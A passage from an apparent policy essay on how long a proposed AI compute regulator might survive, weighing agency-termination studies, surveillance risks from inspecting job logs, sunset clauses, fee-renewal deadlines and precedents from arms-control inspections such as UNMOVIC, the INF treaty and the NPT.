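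But Kaufman's comparison missed every government organisation created after 1923 and closed before 1973, and those on his 1923 list had already survived their earliest years. David Lewis avoided these problems in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) by following agencies from their creation. He found that 62% of those created since 1946 had been terminated by 1997, and that agencies were more likely to be terminated when their political opponents took power. The studies also differ in what they count as termination. Kaufman counted an organisation as surviving even if its name and function changed, so the American testing centre would count as a single survivor under all three of its names.

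Lewis's figures are the better guide to a new compute regulator, because it would be young and politically contested. There is a real danger that it would be abolished early, although the agencies that survived in Kaufman's study suggest that an established inspectorate could last for decades. International bodies can also persist after their inspections stop. UNMOVIC, the UN inspectorate for Iraq, existed until June 2007, more than four years after its last inspection there, and still drew on Iraqi oil money.

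Surveillance is a danger however long a regulator lasts. Inspectors who can read job logs may learn which companies, universities or political groups rent compute and what they do with it. States face a similar risk from international inspectors. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used inspections by UNMOVIC's predecessor to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications, and the reports gave Iraq an argument against inspectors. When the Security Council created UNMOVIC later that year, it required the staff to be international civil servants instead of experts on loan from governments.

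A compute regulator could reduce the risk by collecting totals, such as chip-hours for each job, and leaving customers' names and data with the company unless a court approved access. It could also delete raw records after checking them, but this would weaken continuity of knowledge, because later inspectors might need the old logs to investigate a new suspicion. Instead, the company could keep the logs while the regulator held a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, which would reveal any later change. The regulator would learn less about customers, but it would have to rely on the company not to lose the files.

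### Expiry dates and reviews

A sunset clause ends a law or an office on a set date unless legislators renew it. Texas has applied one to most of its agencies since 1977, usually reviewing each every 12 years, and has abolished or merged more than 80 of them. An agency that isn't renewed normally gets a year to wind down. Legislators must therefore review an agency they might otherwise ignore, but a few opponents can also close it by delaying a vote, as happened with the chemical-security programme.

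When a regulator's funding has an expiry date, the uncertainty begins well before that date. The FDA's power to charge drug companies fees expires every five years. In 2017 officials warned that more than 5,000 employees could receive layoff notices if Congress didn't renew the fees in time. Congress renewed them that August, about six weeks before the deadline, and has renewed them every other time too. The next deadline is 30 September 2027. An agency with a long record of renewals can probably keep most of its staff through such a scare, but a new regulator wouldn't have that record.

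The expiry date would affect the hypothetical inspectorate at least two years in advance, because nobody hired later than that could finish training in time. If recruits stopped applying and inspectors left as quickly as in the two-year hiring freeze, the inspectorate would again be down to 192 inspectors on the day legislators renewed it. Legislators could avoid this by voting on renewal three years before the expiry date and guaranteeing new recruits' contracts beyond it.

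Companies may also expect an investigation to end when the office closes. In the earlier example, even with four visits a year, a breach would become profitable if the company thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the regulator would disappear before finishing the case. Under US law, a company that breaches a temporary statute remains liable after the statute expires, unless the statute provides otherwise. But someone still has to prosecute, so the sunset clause should name another agency to take over the files and unfinished cases.

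A treaty's inspections can expire before the limits they support. The 1987 missile treaty banned a class of missiles indefinitely but allowed inspections for only 13 years, until 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and in 2019 it left the treaty. Inspectors might not have found the missile even if inspections had continued, because they had the right to continuously monitor only one Russian factory. But after 2001 the two countries had to rely on their own intelligence, and they never settled the dispute.

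Periodic review without automatic expiry avoids most of these effects. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely while keeping a review conference every five years. The conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document, but IAEA inspections continued. However, members can ignore a review that has no consequences.

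Legislators could attach expiry dates to the parts of a compute law most likely to become outdated or be abused, such as the training threshold and the power to read job logs. The inspectors, the chip registry and the archive could continue under regular review. If the threshold lapsed by mistake, the regulator would still have the people and records it needed to enforce a new one.
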